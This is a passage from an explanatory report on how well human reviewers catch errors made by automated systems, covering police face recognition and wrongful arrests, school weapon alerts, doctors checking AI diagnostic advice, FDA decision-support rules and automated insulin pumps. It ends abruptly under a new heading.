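In a 2019 study, NIST tested face recognition algorithms using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (Price, 2019) reports that African American women had higher rates of false matches in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Some algorithms did not have this gap, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

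NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, gives newer results for one-to-one comparisons. The test pairs good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall give a false match, then measures the false match rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. It publishes the ratio between the worst and best rates separately for each algorithm, so no single ratio applies to all face recognition. NIST says the differences also appear in many search systems, and grow if both the gallery and the people searched for include the affected group.

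Suppose an algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 10 in 100,000 for another. A search through 100,000 strangers from the culprit's own group would produce about one false match in the first group and ten in the second. If reviewers reject 80% of false matches in both groups, an average of 0.2 and 2 will remain. The review protects many innocent people, but members of the second group still face ten times the risk. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches in that group. They may well be worse at it, because people generally find faces of another race harder to tell apart.

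The gallery can also make accuracy differ between demographic groups. Argueta and colleagues explain that accuracy depends mainly on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photo. If a force has arrested a disproportionate number of young Black men, its mugshots will contain closer look-alikes for them, even if the algorithm treats every group equally.

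The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* is more favourable. It argues that modern face recognition is highly accurate, that poor images have caused most errors, and that companies are less likely to sell the weakest algorithms NIST tests. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother, a NIST scientist, also reports broad gains in accuracy, but he warns about organisations that still use old algorithms. The point about poor images applies mainly to missed matches. According to NIST, false matches occur even between pristine images, mostly because the two faces are similar, so a better camera won't prevent them.

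### How many false matches reviewers catch

Early experiments gave little reason to trust people who do this work every day. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers in Sydney, who had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a screen showed the student standing at their desk. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Experienced officers did no better than recent recruits, perhaps because officers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

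White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested the harder task of reviewing a candidate list in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photos and returned eight look-alikes for each applicant. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced one look-alike with an older photo of the applicant. Passport staff who used such software at work were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and compared faces for much of the day, reached 69%.

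Both experiments are more than ten years old, and algorithms have improved a great deal since. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test in which 801 untrained people each judged 12 pairs of faces. Nine were pairs of different people that four current commercial algorithms had confused, and three were genuine matches. The reviewers did not see the algorithms' verdicts. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that arise at a loose setting, where between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people give a match, and 21% of those that survive a much stricter setting, where the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

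This isn't a reason for police to loosen their settings, because the strict setting is far safer overall. In 100 million comparisons of different people, about 90,000 would fall in the loose range and 900 in the strict one. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of those in the loose range and 21% of those in the strict range, 7,650 and 189 false matches would get through, respectively. But a reviewer's approval of any particular match is weaker evidence at the strict setting than at the loose one.

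The reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. With the formula from the opening section, *d* is 79% at the strict setting and *f* is 33%, so review reduces total errors only if more than about 29% of the matches are false. If 10 in 1,000 matches are false, reviewers like these would catch about 8 of them and reject 327 correct ones. That would be absurd at an airport gate, but a police force might accept it if it considered a wrongly accepted match at least 41 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected one. This seems reasonable when a false match could put an innocent person in jail.

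These figures probably exaggerate how many genuine matches reviewers reject in ordinary use, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the genuine pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest and counted "not sure" as a rejection. But all of the photos were sharp portraits, and an examiner with a blurred frame from a ceiling camera would have much less detail to work with.

The four algorithms were about equally accurate by themselves, but reviewers accepted almost twice as many false matches from some as from others. A police force that compares products only by the software's accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to spot.

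### When the software's verdict comes first

In practice, reviewers usually know what the software concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this knowledge affects judgments with 376 volunteers. Some saw pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people", and others saw no label. When the two faces belonged to different people, 25% of answers were wrong under the label "same person", 17% under "different people" and 19% without a label. The results were the same whether the volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a human. Volunteers could distinguish faces about as well with labels as without them, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match.

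A security team could have reviewers record their own answer to an alert before they see the system's verdict, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this approach with 129 people in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each participant saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and recorded whether they matched. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The verdict improved accuracy overall, most of all under the greatest time pressure. But when the system was wrong, participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some had abandoned correct answers.

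Participants were also less accurate on average than the system. Copying its every verdict would have scored 92.3%, so deferring to it was a sensible way to get a high score, but doing so would have removed the human check entirely. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch errors has to reward them for that, because rewarding overall accuracy encourages them to agree with a system that is usually right.

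Other experiments had similar results. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people often failed to correct the software's mistakes, even on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), the system was right every time, yet no participant matched its accuracy. Seeing only a verdict, rather than a similarity score, also made people more likely to call two faces a match and more overconfident on difficult pairs.

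Police software may show information about a candidate besides a score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to play the examiner. Each compared a photo of a culprit with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they did not pick him more often. In another task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected from an even split.

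If police have arrested one group more often in the past, showing criminal records to examiners will bias them towards choosing people from that group, whatever the faces look like. The experiment can't show whether records influence people more than scores do, because the records task used only Black faces and the scores task used only white faces. In both tasks, more than half of the participants accused somebody.

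### Training and safer procedures

The strongest evidence for human review comes from specialists. Passport examiners outperformed other staff by about 20 percentage points. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people at matching masked faces. It is unclear how much of this skill comes from training rather than natural talent. White and colleagues found large differences between individual officers in both of their studies and recommended choosing staff by testing them.

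Few of the people who run face recognition searches are specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Untrained staff across seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding criminal records and scores from examiners, shuffling the candidates and adding photos of people who can't be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of these photos has made a mistake, so the photos also help measure how often examiners err. They also want a second examiner to check each match without knowing the first examiner's answer. The EU's AI Act has a similar two-person rule for some biometric identification. If two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, only about 4% would get past both.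 But a convincing look-alike is likely to fool both reviewers, so the true figure would be higher.

The main difficulty in comparing faces is that two people can look alike. Even with a perfect procedure, an examiner can correctly report a strong resemblance to the wrong person. Travel records, phone data or an alibi can show that the person was somewhere else, but in the best-documented wrongful arrests nobody checked this evidence in time.

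### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identification cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photo on one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, according to a lawsuit that Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, filed in September 2026. The search returned Lipps as a match, though she lived about 1,200 miles away and says she had never been to North Dakota.

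Two police forces then reviewed the same match. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because they had nothing to corroborate it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Fargo's police sought an arrest warrant. The complaint alleges that Detective Lucas Heck presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that nobody had verified it. It also alleges that he never examined the grandmother's travel or financial records, which placed her in Tennessee during the thefts, and overlooked her neck tattoo, which the woman in the bank footage did not have.

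US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where nobody interviewed her, before her transfer to North Dakota to face eight felony charges. Prosecutors dismissed all eight charges on December 24. By then, according to the complaint, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

Fargo's police and city government admitted investigative errors in March 2026 but are contesting the lawsuit. The mayor said the city had addressed the errors as soon as it found them. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition, reports that police deny wrongdoing. Clearview says its results are meant only as leads. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that West Fargo held the Clearview licence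 and had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use it. West Fargo and the state both had policies against relying on a match alone.

If the complaint is right, Fargo's check failed because nobody looked for evidence beyond the face. The detective had the authority to stop and weeks to make enquiries. A judge who later reads a warrant application can't easily correct this if the application describes the match as an identification, because the match no longer looks uncertain. West Fargo's officers had the same software and the same match, but they insisted on corroboration, and that was enough to stop the case on their side.

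A second opinion does not always prevent a mistaken arrest. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned. According to *Biometric Update*'s article *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger showed an officer a valid driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. The officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to settle who he was. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing office. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

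Police sometimes ask a witness to confirm a face recognition match, but the software picks people who look like the culprit, so the witness may be misled by the same resemblance. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a culprit's face and then look for him among six photos. In the line-ups without the culprit, one photo showed the innocent person whom a face search had ranked as the closest match. Students picked that person in 8% of line-ups when the search had covered 500 images and in 20% when it had covered 24,000. The study used only a few culprits, all Black men, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the danger exists whenever a witness is asked to confirm a match this way.

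An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a lawsuit proceed against a detective who allegedly arrested a man for cheque fraud based only on a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a similar policy.

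Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group that studies police use of technology, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the US that followed a false match. The true number could be much higher, since a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition. Nobody can calculate how often the human check fails without knowing how many searches led to correct arrests and how many false matches officers rejected.

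### Two school weapon alerts

Reviewers have much less time to corroborate a weapon detection match. Software scans a school's camera feeds for objects shaped like guns and sends a picture to a reviewer, who may have only seconds to decide. In two false alarms in late 2025, the process failed at different points.

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a system from the company Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it.

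One evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives a timeline from district records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert |
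| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. As he told The Baltimore Banner, all they found was the crisp packet.

The reviewers had reached the right answer within about two minutes, but the principal did not know it. She contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* reports that the county police called their response appropriate because they had been told of a person with a weapon. Omnilert said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the system worked as designed. That may be true of the software, but the wider process let the principal act on an alert without knowing that someone had cancelled it. The reviewers lacked one of the four conditions for a real check, a working route to act.

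The district responded with annual retraining and clearer steps for alerts after school hours. Retraining helps only if a worried principal remembers it at the right moment. It would be more reliable to send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert and to have the police dispatcher ask the safety department for the alert's current status before officers arrive. The 11 minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report were plenty of time for either step.

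In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a system from the company ZeroEyes reported a man with a gun. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an officer searched classrooms and found nothing. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told him the rifle might be a band instrument. He found a student with a clarinet in the band room, dressed in a military costume for a themed day.

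This time the message reached the police as intended, but the reviewers' judgement was wrong. ZeroEyes depends heavily on that judgement. According to a page from Tyndall Air Force Base, which uses the software, it sends an alert if an object even remotely resembles a gun and leaves the final decision to a person. The reviewers in the Florida case saw a figure in military clothes holding something long, and they apparently did not know about the dress-up day, though somebody in the school office probably did.

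Particle.news' *AI Alert Triggers Florida School Lockdown* reports that ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo defended the decision by arguing that sending officers was better than not responding. He has a good case under the act-or-wait rule for security alerts. If failing to respond to a real gunman would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, officers should respond whenever the chance of a real gun exceeds 1%. This argument supports sending officers, but it doesn't settle what they should be told or how they should treat the first child they see. False alarms at a school can also do serious harm, as Allen's experience shows.

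Officers could set off at once while a reviewer watches the video from before and after the flagged frame and phones the school. If the reviewer is unsure, the dispatcher should tell the officers and send them the picture. In Florida, a second look at the image led to correct doubts about the match, but only after the lockdown had begun. A reviewer could have taken that second look while the officers were driving, without delaying them.

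## Doctors who check AI advice

The reviewers who mistook a clarinet for a rifle probably had seconds to decide and only a picture to judge from. A doctor who gets advice from software can often take longer, examine the patient and order another test. US law relies on this difference. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device because the doctor can check the basis for the advice before acting on it.

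### The legal test

In 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude certain software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on January 29. A program has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from the body such as a heart tracing.
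2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads mammograms therefore remains a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its results, and so does a program that advises patients directly. But a program that takes a kidney patient's diagnosis and test results and lists the treatments in current guidelines can qualify for the exclusion.

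The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating which patients the software is for and what data it needs, and by explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. At a March 2026 town hall, FDA official Aneesh Deoras confirmed that a large language model can also qualify if it gives doctors enough information to review the basis for its output (transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

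Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such a program strictly fails the third criterion because it gives a single answer, but the FDA makes an exception when only one answer is clinically appropriate. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

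The boundary is vague. The law firm Covington's analysis, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Deoras said that some warnings about the next 24 hours could still pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make a program a device.

It makes sense for the FDA to keep its own oversight when doctors have no time to check the software. When they do have time, the fourth criterion requires only that the software make a review possible. It doesn't require evidence that doctors carry out the review or catch mistakes. The FDA may ask a developer about usability testing, though Deoras said it has no specific recommendations on which tests would be enough. In defence of the exclusion, doctors have always consulted textbooks that no device regulator approved,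 and they answer for what they do with the advice. But this defence depends on how well they can notice when the software is wrong.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment on this question. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

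| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. A commercial product would presumably make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, so the percentages may not apply in hospitals.

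*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

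Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors given the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the original advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

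These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the doctors' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points where the advice was wrong. The trial can't show that flawed advice is worse than none, because every doctor had access to ChatGPT. Part of the gap may come from one group having good advice on all six cases and the other on only three.

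The doctors averaged 12.5 minutes per case, so they were not in a hurry. The FDA links automation bias to urgency, citing only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems. Lack of time may well make the problem worse, but even without time pressure, these trained doctors performed worse when the advice was wrong, though they were free to ignore it.

### When doctors can see the sources

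Perhaps doctors would do better if they could see what the advice was based on, as the fourth criterion intends. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording each answer, the doctor saw the answer given by CORA. CORA is a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctor judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

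The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The citations were also informative, since CORA was right far more often when doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer.

But citations also made CORA's mistakes more convincing. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think its citations supported it.

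The counts that Chanda and colleagues give are detailed enough to work out how well the doctors performed as a check on CORA:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%, but they also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. They therefore made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had always copied CORA. By the formula from the opening section, they would have needed to catch 73% of CORA's errors to break even. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the doctor had also been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, and none of those 44 final answers was right.

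This isn't a good reason to remove doctors from the process. The doctors could not examine anyone or ask questions, and language models do well on exam questions. The same model, with the same search system, scored only 62.2% on open-ended questions from recent case reports. If real patients are more like the case reports, CORA would make more mistakes, and a doctor's check would be more useful.

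### Whether doctors and AI do better together

Other trials have shown a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

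Two later randomised trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care in a 2025 trial, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors received its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A later meta-analysis of diagnosis by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors with language models outperformed doctors without them on several measures,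 though the studies varied a lot and publication bias may have inflated the benefit.

These findings are compatible because one compares the team with its better member and the other with the doctor alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs the second comparison. To learn whether the doctor's review makes the AI safer, it needs to compare the team with the AI alone, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

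Some doctors resist bad advice well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read slides with and without an AI system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists did harm by adopting the wrong prediction in only 12 of those. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without help too. But the result suggests that an accurate tool can mislead doctors rarely enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm.

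### Skills after AI becomes routine

A doctor who checks AI advice needs to be able to do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether routine use of AI erodes this ability in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after.

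HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. Patients examined after the change may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors' workload may have grown. Budzyń and colleagues took age and sex into account, but other differences could remain. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system. Even if doctors become less skilled at working without AI, patients may not fare worse overall if AI is nearly always available and helps doctors find more adenomas than the lost skill causes them to miss.

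Still, the result is especially worrying for human oversight, because doctors who come to rely on the software to point out growths will be less likely to notice the ones it misses. Regular practice without AI would help, as it would for security analysts, but patients in those sessions would go without any benefit the AI provides.

### Fewer readings in breast cancer screening

The most favourable evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

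*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which explains why the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Radiologists also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

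The danger was that a low score would reassure the only radiologist who looked at a scan, so that a cancer the AI missed would get past both. Such a cancer may appear later as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these results in January 2026:

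| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set. That is still impressive for a system with nearly half the reading work.

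Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. These results can't show whether the women will live longer.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments that used planted errors. Those experiments measured what doctors do when AI is wrong, while MASAI measured how doctors and AI performed together overall, when AI was usually right. A radiologist may trust a wrong score too much and still find more cancers over a year with AI than without it.

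### Where a doctor's check is worth having

Regulators and clinicians mostly want to keep the doctor's check despite its weaknesses. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on hallucinations in medical AI in February 2025. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, reports that participants preferred AI to support clinical judgement and wanted health professionals to stay in the loop. They acknowledged that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations and recommended combining human review with automated checks. Some proposed matching supervision to risk, by ruling out unsupervised use where errors could be severe and by closely monitoring tasks such as summarising records.

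Software can also make its failures easier for a doctor to notice. The workshop discussed SmartGuideline, which answers clinical questions from UK guidelines and declines to answer if it can't find the information. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, whereas GPT-4o produced 6 in 80. But in 35 tests it wrongly reported the information as missing. That error is easier to catch than an invented answer, because the doctor knows to look elsewhere. Participants rightly worried about answers that leave out something important without the doctor being able to tell.

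A check is most convincing when the doctor and the AI reach their conclusions separately. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how scans above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and two radiologists plus AI found more than two radiologists alone. The AI alone also found about as many cancers as two radiologists, so the study supports adding an independent reader more strongly than it supports requiring that reader to be human.

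Doctors can also use help deciding which AI advice to check most closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, 72 doctors worked through six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The rating would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

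Explanations alone are a poor safeguard. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In the trial in Pakistan, training and ample time were not enough either, though doctors do need time to review the advice.

It is also not enough for doctors to write down their own answer first. The dermatologists still gave up correct answers, as did the volunteers in the face-matching experiment. A hospital could instead send disagreements to a second doctor who sees both answers without knowing which came from the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, only one of the doctor's and the AI's answers was right in 219 of the 736 decisions, so roughly a third of cases would need a second look. Both were wrong in another 44, and nobody would be alerted if they made the same mistake.

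## Devices that already act without a clinician's approval

The doctors in those studies could reject the software's advice before it affected a patient, but some medical devices act without a clinician's approval. In 1980, surgeons first implanted a defibrillator that detects and treats dangerous heart rhythms by itself. The FDA approved the first insulin pump that adjusts its own background dose in 2016. In 2018, it authorised software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. All three came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

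Only the eye-screening software learned its task from examples, as most current AI does. Defibrillators have mostly relied on deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues write in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the automated insulin systems on the market do not use machine learning, although they expect some to adopt it soon. Several of these systems predict glucose with a mathematical model, so a broad definition of AI would include them.

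### An insulin pump's five-minute cycle

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without enough insulin, glucose rises and the blood can become dangerously acidic within hours, but too much insulin can lower glucose so far that the person loses consciousness or dies. An insulin pump supplies a steady background flow, plus larger doses for meals and high glucose.

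An automated insulin pump is a closed-loop device, which measures the body, calculates a treatment and delivers it without anyone approving each step. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading about every five minutes, so the pump makes about 288 dosing decisions a day. If a clinician took two minutes to approve each one, a single patient would require about 9.6 hours of work a day, much of it at night. Clinicians therefore can't approve every dose, because the decisions come too quickly and there are too many of them.

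Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) describes one such system in detail. After each reading, the pump predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and responds according to fixed thresholds:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| 70 or below | Stops the background insulin if necessary |
| Above 70, up to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| Between 112.5 and 160 | Keeps the patient's preset rate |
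| 160 or above | Increases it, up to a calculated maximum |
| 180 or above | Can also give a correction dose |

The pump gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, and none within an hour of a dose the patient gave. No automatic correction can exceed 6 units. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the pump would need about 2 units to bring a predicted 210 down to its target of 110. The cap limits the size of an error, but a mistaken dose of 6 units could still lower glucose by 300 mg/dL, which could kill a patient whose true level was normal. The hour's wait allows about 12 more glucose readings before the pump can repeat the mistake.

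Unlike an analyst's decision to disconnect a laptop, a dose of insulin can't be reversed. The pump can stop the flow and the patient can eat sugar, but the insulin already delivered keeps working for hours. This is a good reason to adjust the background flow in small steps and reserve larger doses for clearer cases. The system also gives no automatic correction doses in sleep mode, so it can't take its largest single action when the patient is least able to notice a mistake.

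Automatic suspension of insulin also needs a time limit. Tandem's older Basal-IQ feature suspended delivery when it predicted low glucose and resumed when glucose began to rise. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, it also resumed delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute window. Without that rule, a sensor stuck on a low reading could have left the patient without background insulin all night.

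The patient still has to respond to alarms, treat low glucose with sugar, replace the tubing and enter the carbohydrates in each meal so that the pump can calculate a dose. Tandem Diabetes Care warns that patients must be ready to take over manual control at any time. They can cancel an automatic correction dose while the pump is delivering it, which formally puts them on the loop. But the pump doesn't beep or vibrate when such a dose starts, so a patient who is asleep or not looking at the screen is effectively out of the loop.

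In exchange, patients get better glucose control than most manage by themselves. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in a randomised trial of 168 people. After six months, those using the automated system had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 71% of the time, compared with 59% for those using a sensor and pump without this automation. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

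### What the pump does when readings stop

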